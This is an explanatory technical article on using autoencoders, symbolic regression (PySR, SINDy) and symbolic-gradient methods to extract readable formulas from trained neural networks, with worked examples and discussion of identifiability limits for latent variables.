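# Autoencoders for symbolic distillation of black-box models

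## Black-box models, autoencoders and the search for formulas

Symbolic distillation replaces a trained neural network, or part of one, with a formula, a set of equations or a short program that a person can read. A search program runs the network on many inputs, records the outputs, and looks for a compact expression that gives nearly the same numbers. Such searches work well with a handful of variables but poorly with a hundred. Autoencoders, neural networks that compress long lists of numbers into short ones, are one way to reduce the number of variables.

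### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sums, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone who has the parameters can compute the output for any input, but the network is a "black box" here in the sense that looking at its parameters does not reveal which function it computes.

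Even a small neural network is hard to interpret. One with 100 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 20,301 parameters, and none of them stands for a mass or a temperature. Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, note that such models usually have far more parameters than the system they describe has dimensions, and that networks tend to fail outside the range of their training data. Gilpin (2023), in *Generative learning for nonlinear dynamics*, points out that many different trained models can do equally well on the same task, so a close reading of one set of parameters may turn up features that arose by chance in that training run. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, warn that training can split a single function across several components, in which case a formula for any one component means little.

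### Autoencoders

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $\varphi$ takes an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, and turns it into a much shorter list $z = \varphi(x)$ of $d$ numbers. These are the latent variables. The decoder $\psi$ takes $z$ and tries to rebuild $x$. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \lVert x - \psi(\varphi(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

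This is the squared distance between the input and its rebuilt copy, which training reduces over all the examples. The person who sets up the network picks $d$ beforehand. If $n$ is 100 and $d$ is 3, the decoder can only succeed if the hundred numbers really vary in about three independent ways, as the readings of a hundred sensors on one simple machine might. Principal component analysis, an older statistical method, does the same job with straight lines and flat planes; an autoencoder can follow curved surfaces too. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use on language models, go the other way: they produce very many latent variables, with only a few active for any one input.)

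Latent variables that give a low reconstruction loss keep enough information to rebuild the data, but they may not obey a simple equation. Champion and colleagues make this point about systems that change over time, and they address the problem by training the autoencoder and the equation together.

### Genetic search over expression trees

Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical expression that fits given inputs and outputs, finding both the form of the expression and the numbers in it. In ordinary regression, a person first chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the numbers, such as the slope.

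The most common approach treats a formula as a tree. In the tree for $x_0 \cdot x_0 + \cos(x_3)$, the plus sign is at the top, with a multiplication sign and a cosine below it and the variables at the bottom. This tree has six nodes, and the node count is the usual measure of complexity. PySR, an open-source package that many distillation studies use, evolves such trees. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, describes a procedure that starts from several separate populations of small random expressions. Within a population, the program draws a few expressions at random, ranks them by how well they fit, and usually picks the best as the winner. It copies the winner and mutates the copy, for example by swapping a plus for a times, altering a constant, inserting a node or deleting a branch. Occasionally it exchanges branches between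 two winners instead (crossover). The new expression then replaces the oldest member of the population rather than the worst. Cranmer adopted this rule because it keeps a population from settling too early on one mediocre form.

After many such rounds, the program simplifies the algebra and tunes the constants with a standard numerical optimiser. It does not simplify at every step because that would remove redundant expressions that could lead to useful ones. For example, $x \cdot x - x \cdot x$ is zero, but a single mutation turns it into $x \cdot x - x \cdot y$. Some expressions also migrate between populations.

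The search returns a list of formulas, with the most accurate one it found at each level of complexity. After removing any that a simpler formula equals or beats, one has the Pareto front: the expressions that no other candidate beats on both error and size. Somebody, or some rule, still has to choose one. PySR's rule uses a score, which for the $j$-th formula on the list is

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j / \text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}}$$

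It is the drop in the logarithm of the error per added node. PySR's introduction, *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, has an example small enough to check by hand. The data are 100 points with five inputs each, and the true formula, $2.5382\cos(x_3) + x_0^2 - 0.5$, uses only two of those inputs.

| Formula found | Complexity | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.432$ | 1 | 42.354 | (start) |
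| $x_0^2$ | 3 | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| $x_0^2 - 0.281$ | 5 | 3.358 | 0.012 |
| $x_0^2 + \cos x_3$ | 6 | 1.368 | 0.898 |
| $x_0^2 + 2.457\cos x_3$ | 8 | 0.246 | 0.857 |
| $x_0^2 + 2.538(\cos x_3 - 0.197)$ | 10 | 0.000 | infinite |

Multiplying out the last row gives the true formula. The score measures how much added complexity improves the fit. The third row has two extra nodes but fits almost no better, so its score is 0.012.

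The score can favor a formula that is too simple. If the search in the same table had stopped at complexity 8, the highest score would have belonged to $x_0^2$, which omits the cosine, because the error fell so much between the constant and $x_0^2$. The default setting in PySR's *API Reference* guards against this by considering only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one. Under that rule, the truncated search would have returned the formula of complexity 8. The threshold is a convention, and changing it can change which formula the same search returns.

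### Sparse regression over a fixed list

The other main form of equation search gives up some freedom in exchange for speed. SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, looks for an equation of motion, meaning a rule for how fast each variable changes given the current state. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, assume that the rule is a sum of a few terms and that those terms are on a list, the library, which the user writes down beforehand. The problem becomes

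$$\dot{X} = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

In the equation $\dot{X} = \Theta(X)\Xi$, each row of $\dot{X}$ holds the rates of change at one moment. Each column of the library $\Theta(X)$ holds the values of one candidate term, such as $x$, $xy$ or $\sin x$, at all the recorded moments. The matrix $\Xi$ holds the unknown coefficients, one for each candidate term in each of the system's equations.

Ordinary least squares would solve this at once, but it would give nearly every term some small coefficient. Brunton and colleagues therefore set every coefficient below a cutoff $\lambda$ to zero, fit the surviving terms again, apply the cutoff again, and repeat until the list of survivors stops changing. Their standard illustration is the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection whose behaviour is chaotic:

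$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

A library of all terms up to degree two in three variables has ten entries, so three equations have thirty coefficients. The true system uses seven of them, and the cutoff is meant to remove the other twenty-three.

Each pass is a linear problem, so SINDy is fast and does not need to breed trees. But Tan and colleagues point out that its equations can only be weighted sums of terms from the library, so it cannot find a term the library lacks, however good the data are. SINDy also needs derivatives. Estimating them from noisy measurements by taking differences magnifies the noise, so Brunton and colleagues smooth the derivatives before fitting. To choose the cutoff $\lambda$, they recommend trying several values on held-out data and taking the one at the "elbow", beyond which further terms hardly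 reduce the error.

### Why the number of variables matters so much

Counting the candidate expressions shows why compression helps. In *A Latent Space Optimization Approach for Symbolic Discovery of Dynamical Models*, Liu and Mitrai (2026) search over trees with up to 15 nodes, using three operators (plus, minus, times), two variables and a constant. The full tree alone has seven operators above eight end points. Each operator position can hold any of the three operators, and each end point can hold any variable or the constant, so $d$ variables give $3^7 \times (d+1)^8$ expressions. The last column below gives the number of terms in a SINDy library of all polynomials up to degree three.

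| Variables | Expressions on one 15-node tree | Terms in a cubic library |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 million | 10 |
| 3 | 143 million | 20 |
| 10 | 469 billion | 286 |
| 100 | $2.4 \times 10^{19}$ | 176,851 |

Going from two variables to three multiplies the number of trees by ten. This count overstates the number of different functions because many trees are duplicates ($a+b$ and $b+a$), but it also leaves out every other tree shape and every possible value of the constants. The library of candidate terms grows far more slowly, but 100 variables still mean 100 equations to fit, with almost 18 million coefficients in total, and the method needs many more recorded moments than candidate terms. A genetic search does not visit every tree, but it still has to find good ones among them, so PySR's documentation advises that symbolic regression works best on low-dimensional data.

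An encoder that turns 100 measurements into three latent variables moves the search from the bottom row of the table to the second. The right variables may also make the formula itself shorter. Champion and colleagues give the example of planetary motion, which was awkward to describe with the Earth at the centre and much simpler with the Sun there.

Besides compressing data, a network can help by splitting a problem into parts. Tan and colleagues consider one particle among 100, whose acceleration is some function $a$ of a sum of pairwise forces $b$. If the search has $N$ candidates for each function and only the final acceleration to fit, it must consider $N^2$ combinations. If a network computes $b$ in one component and $a$ in another, the search can fit each function separately and consider only $2N$ candidates. With a million candidates for each function, that is two million instead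 of a trillion. The saving depends on the network keeping the two functions separate, which its designers have to build in.

### Three things to distil

Suppose a network takes in video of a swinging pendulum and predicts the frames that follow, and suppose its encoder has reduced each short clip to two latent variables that happen to be the angle and the speed of the swing. There are three different places to look for a formula:

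- the map from the inputs to a latent variable, here from thousands of pixels to the angle;
- the latent dynamics, here the rule by which angle and speed change, for which the textbook formula is an acceleration proportional to $-\sin\theta$;
- the map from the latent variables to the output, here from the angle back to pixels.

The latent dynamics are the easiest target because they take in only two variables and give two rates of change. The map back to the output also starts from two variables, but a picture has thousands of pixels, and a tool such as SymTorch fits a separate formula to each output. This map would also be easy if the network's output were a single number, such as the energy of the swing. Compression doesn't help with the map from the inputs to a latent variable, because the formula would still have to take in all the pixels.

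So a study can end up with an equation for variables that nobody can define. Gilpin accepts a version of this trade-off, arguing that a latent space can help explain how a model works even if the map into it stays opaque. That is fair, but a reader who has an equation for $z_1$ and $z_2$ still has to find out what $z_1$ is, perhaps by plotting it against known quantities, and it may not correspond to any of them.

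### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a formula reproduces the model it came from. Accuracy is how closely a formula, or a model, matches the data or the true system. Suppose the true law is $y = x^2$ and the trained network computes $x^2 + 0.1x$. Then:

- the formula $x^2 + 0.1x$ has perfect fidelity and gets the law wrong;
- the formula $x^2$ has perfect accuracy and gets the network wrong.

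Someone who wants to know about the world should prefer $x^2$, but someone who wants to know what the network will do, perhaps because a machine relies on it, needs $x^2 + 0.1x$, which includes the network's error. The search software does not distinguish between these purposes. PySR reports one loss, which measures fidelity to the network if the targets were the network's outputs and accuracy if they were measurements.

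Both cases occur in practice, and *SymTorch* has an example of each. Tan and colleagues trained a network on a single simulated run of the Lorenz system and distilled its latent dynamics into formulas. On 200 new runs, the formulas predicted substantially better than the network did. They could only be more accurate by differing from the network, so imperfect fidelity was desirable in this case.

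Arithmetic provides the opposite case. When they distilled how a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, multiplies two three-digit numbers, the selected formula was the plain product plus a correction, $x_1/(1.66 - 31.3\sin x_0)$. This formula is mathematically wrong, but it matched the model's answers more closely than the plain product, which was also on the Pareto front, where every step up in complexity must lower the error. The closer match doesn't establish that the model computes anything like a sine. The sine of a three-digit whole number jumps around from one number to the next, so a search can use such a term to fit irregular errors.

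### Autoencoders trained on formulas

Other work in symbolic regression uses autoencoders for a different purpose. It trains them on formulas, so that the encoder turns a formula into a point in a continuous space and the decoder turns a point back into a formula. The search then moves through this space instead of editing expression trees.

Changing one symbol in a formula can change its values completely, while $\cos^2 x$ and $1 - \sin^2 x$ look different but are equal everywhere. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GENSR* that the fitting error is therefore a poor guide to which edit a tree search should try next. To avoid this, they trained a variational autoencoder, whose encoder maps each input to a small cloud of points instead of a single point, on about five million pairs of equations and sample data. One branch receives the equation and the data, the other receives only the data,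 and training pulls their clouds together. When the equation is unknown, the data-only branch supplies a starting region. The search samples points there, decodes them, tunes the constants, and shifts the region towards the formulas that best balance fit and brevity. In an interpolation example in *GENSR*, every step on the straight line between two formulas decoded to a valid formula, whereas two earlier systems often produced invalid strings.

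*Symbolic Regression via Latent Iterative Refinement* (Chu, Vishwanath and Ganesh, 2026) introduces Latent Equation Embedding, which adds a second decoder that predicts a formula's numerical values from its point in the latent space. This encourages formulas that produce similar values to lie close together. The search decodes a candidate, feeds it back into the encoder along with the data, and repeats. It finds much shorter formulas than GenSR, but they are less accurate.

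Liu and Mitrai test most directly whether such a space saves effort. They simulated a stirred chemical reactor in which the concentration $x_1$ depends on the feed flow $x_2$ through $\dot{x}_1 = 2x_2 - x_1x_2 - 2x_1$, and recorded 1,005 noisy points from five starting concentrations. Their autoencoder, trained on random expression trees, represents each tree as 15 numbers. The search tries 30 random trees and then uses Bayesian optimisation, which updates a statistical estimate of the error across the space and picks the next point where an improvement looks likely. They compared this method with EDHiE, an evolutionary search through the 32-dimensional formula space from Mežnar, Džeroski and Todorovski's *Efficient Generator of Mathematical Expressions for Symbolic Regression* (2023). They ran each method ten times, with 100 candidate formulas per run. Their method found the true equation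 in seven runs and EDHiE in none.

Liu and Mitrai's method clearly does better when few candidates are allowed, but that limit favors it. Evolutionary methods rely on large populations, and EDHiE did find the equation after about 1,500 candidates when it had no limit. Each candidate also takes Liu and Mitrai's method longer, because it solves for the best possible constants while EDHiE uses a quicker local fit. Their method therefore needs fewer trials in this test, but computing time may not fall by the same factor.

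These methods shorten the search by compressing the space of formulas, but they do not reduce the size of the model being explained. Liu and Mitrai's equation has two variables, and Chu and colleagues trained on formulas with at most ten variables. A black box with several hundred inputs still needs a separate step to reduce them before either method can start.

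## What mathematics says about the formula of a latent variable

Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same data equally well and still produce different latent variables. A formula for a latent variable, or for how it changes over time, therefore depends partly on which of many equivalent networks training happened to produce. Extra assumptions remove some of this ambiguity, and a search that matches gradients can work around much of the rest.

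### One variable on many scales

Take an autoencoder with encoder $\varphi$ and decoder $\psi$, and let $h$ be any invertible function of the latent variable, such as doubling or cubing. Replace the encoder with $h(\varphi(x))$, and let the new decoder undo $h$ before it does anything else. The rebuilt copy of the input is then

$$\psi\big(h^{-1}(h(\varphi(x)))\big) = \psi(\varphi(x)),$$

which is what it was before. Training may reach some versions more easily than others, but the reconstruction loss is identical for all of them.

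The equation of motion does change. Suppose the latent variable decays according to $dz/dt = -z$. By the chain rule, $w = z^3$ changes at the rate $3z^2 \cdot dz/dt = -3z^3$, which is $-3w$. Other choices of $w$ give other equations:

| Latent variable | Its equation of motion |
|---|---|
| $z$ | $dz/dt = -z$ |
| $w = z^3$ | $dw/dt = -3w$ |
| $w = e^z$ | $dw/dt = -w \ln w$ |
| $w = -\ln z$ (for positive $z$) | $dw/dt = 1$ |

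All four rows describe the same decay. A polynomial SINDy library contains $z$ and $w$ but not $w \ln w$, so SINDy could find the exact law in the first two rows but only an approximation in the third. In the last row, the latent variable grows at a constant rate, and the decoder alone produces the decay.

Choosing the simplest equation helps only partly, because the first two rows are equally simple. Since $w = z^5$ would give $-5w$, the coefficient in such an equation need not be a property of the system. Other facts depend less on the choice of variable. Each of the first three rows has one resting state (at $z = 0$, $w = 0$ and $w = 1$, respectively), and nearby states return to it. Very close to the resting state, the rate of return is also the same for $z$ and $e^z$. Cubing changes this rate because the curve $z^3$ is flat at zero.

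### Several variables mixed together

With two or more latent variables, $h$ can also mix them. In suitable units, a pendulum with angle $\theta$ and speed $\omega$ obeys $\dot\theta = \omega$ and $\dot\omega = -\sin\theta$. An encoder might instead deliver $u = \theta + \omega$ and $v = \theta - \omega$, which carry the same information. Their equations are

$$\dot u = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - v) - \sin\tfrac{1}{2}(u + v), \qquad \dot v = \tfrac{1}{2}(u - v) + \sin\tfrac{1}{2}(u + v).$$

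These are correct, but they are longer, and neither variable is the angle or the speed.

One remedy is to require that the latent variables be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about another. This works when the mixing is linear. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the theory of independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent signals from weighted sums of them. If the signals do not follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, the recovered signals are unique except for their order, sign and scale.

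For nonlinear mixing, independence is far too weak to identify the latent variables, as a 1952 construction by Georges Darmois shows. For any two measured quantities, such as people's height and weight, one can replace weight with a percentile, the share of people of the same height who weigh less. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine weight. One could also get an independent pair by keeping weight and turning height into a percentile, or by starting with an arbitrary combination of the two. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. Knowing how the true variables are distributed doesn't help either, because one can stretch the false ones until their distributions match.

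Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result about "disentangled" latent variables. In a disentangled representation, changing one true factor, such as the position of an object in a picture, changes only one latent variable. Their theorem starts from any distribution in which $d > 1$ latent variables are independent. There are then infinitely many invertible functions $h$ for which $h(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

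$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Each new variable depends on every old one, yet a decoder that undoes $h$ produces the same data. The simplest example is two independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent Gaussians with the same variance. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

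Locatello and colleagues added that this does not rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen network can exploit. To test this, they trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven image data sets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each, more than 12,000 models in all. The random start and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method, and there was no apparent way to identify the good models without the true labels. If a formula is distilled from one trained autoencoder, another random start could therefore give different variables.

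### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, showed that one more observed quantity can remove the mixing. Call it $u$. It could be a class label, or the segment of a recording from which a measurement comes. Their identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) assumes that the latent variables are independent once $u$ is known, and that their distributions change with $u$:

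$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_i p_i(z_i \mid u).$$

The rotation example shows why this helps. Suppose that in one segment of a recording $z_1$ has variance 1 and $z_2$ has variance 4. After the 45-degree rotation, the two rotated variables have covariance $(1 - 4)/2 = -1.5$, so they are no longer independent and the rotated model violates the assumption. If only the averages changed between segments and the variances stayed equal, the rotation would still be undetectable. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that their result does not cover Gaussian variables when only the averages vary.

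The theorem requires that the decoder never send two latent points to the same output and that each $p_i$ belong to the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. It also requires $u$ to take at least $nk + 1$ sufficiently different values, where $n$ is the number of latent variables and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in each one's distribution. Five Gaussian variables with changing averages and variances would need 11 values. Under these and some further smoothness conditions, any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same latent variables, except for their order and a separate function applied to each one.

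In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 segments, the iVAE's latent variables had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three ordinary variational autoencoders failed to recover them. The published theorem also included discrete observations, but that claim was withdrawn after an error was found in that part of the proof.

Other assumptions can lead to similar results. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) obtains the same kind of uniqueness without $u$ by restricting how the latent variables combine to produce the data. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe results for time series in which each latent variable has its own pattern over time and is independent of the others at every time lag.

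The condition that latent variables be independent across time lags is a problem for anyone who wants an equation of motion. A pendulum's speed now affects its angle a moment later, so the two violate this condition, as do most variables that interact. *Verifier-Guided Model Discovery for Physical Dynamical Systems with Pretrained Symbolic Transformers* (2026) takes a more modest approach, fixing the autoencoder's coordinates first and judging the equation's uniqueness only relative to those coordinates.

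Even the iVAE theorem determines each latent variable only up to its own unknown function, and Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that nonlinear ICA can never rule out a monotonic rescaling (one that always rises or always falls). Khemakhem and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may be inconsequential in many applications, which seems right for sorting data or generating new examples. But it matters a great deal for a formula, because such a rescaling changes $-z$ to $-w \ln w$ in the decay example.

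### Comparing latent variables with known quantities

Before researchers searched for formulas in latent variables, they mostly compared the variables with quantities they already had in mind. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger et al., 2018) introduced the best-known example, SciNet, a network modelled on how a physicist reasons. An encoder compresses observations into a few latent variables. The decoder receives those variables and a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time, and must output the answer. The latent variables only have to hold the information needed to answer the questions, because SciNet does not have to reconstruct its input.

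In one test, SciNet had three latent variables and received 50 positions of a simulated damped pendulum over five seconds. The spring constant and damping factor varied between simulations. Iten and colleagues plotted each latent variable against these two parameters and found that one varied almost linearly with the damping factor, another did so with the spring constant, and the third stayed nearly constant. The predicted positions were off by less than 2% of the swing's amplitude. In a test with two colliding particles, a single latent variable varied with the total angular momentum.

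The astronomical test by Iten and colleagues shows the mixing problem. The input was the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and the latent variables could change only by a constant amount at each time step. The trained network stored linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. In the simulation, both planets moved on circular orbits at constant speed, so any weighted sum of their angles also changes by a constant amount at each step. The constraint therefore favoured a Sun-centred description but could not separate Earth's angle from that of Mars.

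The number of latent variables is more robust. Iten and colleagues prove that, if the decoder is smooth, this number cannot fall below the number of independent quantities that the questions depend on. When they trained SciNet on measurements of quantum bits, the error stopped falling at two latent variables for one quantum bit and six for two, the numbers that quantum theory requires.

These plots only work if someone has already thought of the right quantity. Iten and colleagues proposed symbolic regression as a next step, and others have since used it. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a study of the Kondo effect, in which magnetic impurities alter how electrons move through a metal. The researchers trained variational autoencoders on spectra, coloured the latent space by known physical parameters, and found latent variables that matched some of them, including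 the Kondo temperature. They then used symbolic regression to find expressions for these quantities.

### Matching the direction of gradients

Fitting a formula directly to a latent variable's values also fits the variable's arbitrary scale. If the encoder computes $f = h(g)$, where $g$ is a simple quantity such as energy and $h$ is a complicated function produced by training, then $f$ may have no short formula even though $g$ does. Patel and Wetzel (2025), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, search for $g$ without needing to know $h$.

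They use the gradient, the list of a function's rates of change with respect to each input, which points in the direction of steepest increase. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x) = h'(g(x))\, \nabla g(x).$$

The factor $h'(g(x))$ is a single number at each point, so it can change the length of the gradient of $g$ and, if negative, reverse its direction, but it cannot change the direction in any other way. If $h$ is increasing, the gradients of $g(x)$ and $h(g(x))$ are identical after each is divided by its own length.

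The method has three steps. First, one trains the network. Next, one chooses a neuron, computes its gradient at many inputs, and scales each gradient to length one. A genetic search like PySR's then breeds expression trees $T$, but with a different loss:

$$\text{loss}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \frac{\nabla T(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla T(x_i)\rVert} - \frac{\nabla f(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla f(x_i)\rVert} \right\rVert^2.$$

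A small case is easy to check by hand. Let $g = x^2 + v^2$, which is proportional to the energy of a mass on a spring in suitable units, and let the neuron compute $f = e^g$. At the point $x = 3$, $v = 4$:

| Function | Gradient at (3, 4) | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| $g = x^2 + v^2$ | $(6, 8)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| $f = e^g$ | $e^{25} \cdot (6, 8)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |
| $xv$ | $(4, 3)$ | $(0.8, 0.6)$ |
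| $3x + 4v$ | $(3, 4)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ |

The neuron's gradient is about 72 billion times as long as that of $g$, but the scaling removes this difference. The candidate $xv$ fails. The candidate in the last row, $3x + 4v$, matches only by coincidence. At $(4, 3)$ its scaled gradient is still $(0.6, 0.8)$, while that of $g$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$, so the search needs many points.

The method also relies on the converse, that matching gradient directions everywhere imply $f = h(g)$. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024), which introduced the method, proves this. The idea is that if the gradients are parallel, moving along a contour line of $g$ never changes $f$, so $f$ can depend only on the value of $g$.

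Wetzel assumes that the data fill a bounded region without holes, but this is not quite enough to guarantee that a neuron whose gradient is parallel to that of $g$ is a function of $g$. For example, in a U-shaped region where $g$ is the height, a neuron's output could rise slowly up the left arm and quickly up the right arm. Its gradient would point straight up everywhere, as the gradient of $g$ does, but its values at equal heights in the two arms would differ. The search would still return the height, which would describe the neuron incompletely. Patel and Wetzel mention that their method can give an answer that is only piecewise correct, though they did not see this happen.

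The gradients of a trained network must also be accurate enough to use. Wetzel recommends smooth activation functions, because the common ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, has a kink at zero. He also advises removing a final sigmoid (an S-shaped function that squeezes outputs between 0 and 1). The sigmoid is almost flat at both ends, so its gradient there is tiny, and dividing a tiny gradient by its length magnifies any numerical error. *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) reports relative errors of about one part in a thousand in the gradients of its trained networks.

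That work looks for the same kind of hidden quantity with second derivatives. If $f = G(s)$, where $s$ is a sum of separate functions of each input, then for every pair of different inputs $i$ and $j$

$$\frac{\partial_i \partial_j f}{\partial_i f \, \partial_j f} = \frac{G''(s)}{G'(s)^2}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the pair. With three or more inputs, one can therefore test for this structure before searching for a formula. The method can find quantities such as $x_0^2 + x_1^3 + x_2^2$ under an unknown $G$, but the quantity must be a sum, which Patel and Wetzel's search does not require.

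The formula for $g$ does not reproduce the neuron's output without $h$, so $g$ alone has no fidelity in the usual sense. Finding $h$ is a small task, since it maps one number to one number. Plotting the neuron's values against $g$ shows the curve of $h$, and a wide scatter around that curve would suggest that $g$ is wrong.

### Twelve tests with Siamese networks

Patel and Wetzel tested the method on Siamese networks, which learn to tell whether two inputs belong together. During training, such a network receives an anchor $A$, an input $P$ of the same class and an input $N$ of a different class, and the same subnetwork $f$ processes all three. With $d$ as the squared distance, the loss is

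$$\max\big(d(f(A), f(P)) - d(f(A), f(N)) + \alpha,\ 0\big),$$

which falls to zero once $N$ is farther from $A$ than $P$ is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. If $A$ and $P$ are the same particle at two moments of its flight and $N$ is a particle on another path, an effective solution is for $f$ to compute something that stays constant along a path, such as energy.

The matrix tests work the same way, with $P = MAM^{-1}$ for a random invertible matrix $M$, so $P$ has the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and determinant as $A$. For spacetime and electromagnetic fields, $P$ is $A$ as measured by an observer moving at a different speed. The latent layer has a single neuron in every test.

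| Data | Known quantity | Expression found |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 matrices with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ | $a + d$ | $(a + d)/(-0.878)$ |
| 2×2 matrices of equal trace | $ad - bc$ | $bc - ad$ |
| 3×3 matrices | $A_{11} + A_{22} + A_{33}$ | the same |
| 3×3 antisymmetric matrices | $A_{ij}^2$, summed over the three entries above the diagonal | $A_{ij}A_{ji}$, summed over the same entries |
| 4×4 matrices | $A_{11} + A_{22} + A_{33} + A_{44}$ | the same |
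| Electromagnetic field | $E_1B_1 + E_2B_2 + E_3B_3$ | the same |
| Motion, potential $\frac12 x^2$ | $\frac12 v^2 + \frac12 x^2$ | $v^2 + x^2$ |
| Motion, potential $\sin x$ | $\frac12 v^2 + \sin x$ | $v^2 + \sin x + \sin x$ |
| Motion, potential $\frac12 x^2 + \frac14 x^4$ | $\frac12 v^2 + \frac12 x^2 + \frac14 x^4$ | $v^2 + x^2 + 0.513x^4$ |
| Motion, potential $\frac12 x^2 + e^{x+1}$ | $\frac12 v^2 + \frac12 x^2 + e^{x+1}$ | $v^2 + x^2 + e^{x+1.684}$ |
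| Motion in a plane | $x_1v_2 - x_2v_1$ | $x_2v_1 - x_1v_2$ |
| Spacetime events | $t^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 - x_3^2$ | $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - (t^2 - x_3^2)$ |

All twelve formulas match the known quantity apart from scale, sign and small errors in the constants. The energies are doubled because scaled gradients contain no information about size and $v^2 + x^2$ is shorter than the textbook form. Doubling $e^{x+1}$ gives $e^{x+1.693}$, so the 1.684 in the table makes that term wrong by about 1%.

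Five results have the opposite sign, including the one for antisymmetric matrices, where $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. The training loss is the same whether the neuron rises or falls with the determinant, and the formula found by the search follows the neuron's direction.

Patel and Wetzel plotted the neurons' values against the true quantities. The plots for the trace were nearly straight lines, so a simpler method would have worked there, but most of the others were curved. An earlier study, *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (2020), had recovered angular momentum and the spacetime interval from such networks by fitting polynomials, which is easier when the neuron's value is a roughly linear function of the quantity.

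### How far the method reaches

These tests show that the search can find a formula when one exists. They are weaker evidence that a scientist could use it to find an unknown law, because the search returns a Pareto front of expressions, and Patel and Wetzel reported the one closest to the known answer. That expression often came at the steepest drop in error, so a rule like PySR's score would probably have chosen it in many cases, but not necessarily all.

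For the potential with the $x^4$ term, the front also included a candidate containing $e^{x^2}$, which agrees with the true energy up to fourth order in $x$. The two are almost indistinguishable near $x = 0$, but at $x = 1$, $e^{x^2}$ is 2.72 and the corresponding polynomial, $1 + x^2 + \frac12 x^4$, is 2.5.

They also widened the range of the training data when a network had learned only a polynomial approximation to the right quantity. With 2×2 matrices, the network learned the trace first, and they obtained the determinant only by training on matrices that all had the same trace. A scientist could do this without knowing the answer, by finding one conserved quantity, holding it fixed and training again, but would need to be able to produce such data on demand.

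The chain rule applies to autoencoders as well as Siamese networks, so one can compute the gradient of an autoencoder's latent variable in the same way. But compression does not make it easier to search for a formula that maps the inputs to a latent variable, and the largest test had only 16 inputs.

Autoencoders add another difficulty, because training does not determine how a neuron responds to changes that never occur in the data. Suppose two sensors always give the same reading. An encoder might compute $x_1$, $x_2$ or $3x_1 - 2x_2$, which are equal on every data point. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(3, -2)$, so the search would return three different formulas for what is in effect one variable. When 100 measurements vary in only three independent ways, training leaves the gradient undetermined in 97 directions at each point. One could compare only the part of the gradient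 that lies along the data, which the decoder's derivatives would identify, but Patel and Wetzel's loss compares the whole gradient.

The argument also assumes that one neuron carries one quantity. If the neuron mixes two, so that $f = F(g_1, g_2)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla f = \frac{\partial F}{\partial g_1}\nabla g_1 + \frac{\partial F}{\partial g_2}\nabla g_2,$$

and the direction matches neither quantity. Take $g_1 = x^2 + v^2$ and $g_2 = xv$ at the point $(3, 4)$ again. Their scaled gradients are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. A neuron that computes $g_1 + g_2$ has the gradient $(10, 11)$, or $(0.67, 0.74)$ after scaling, which lies between them.

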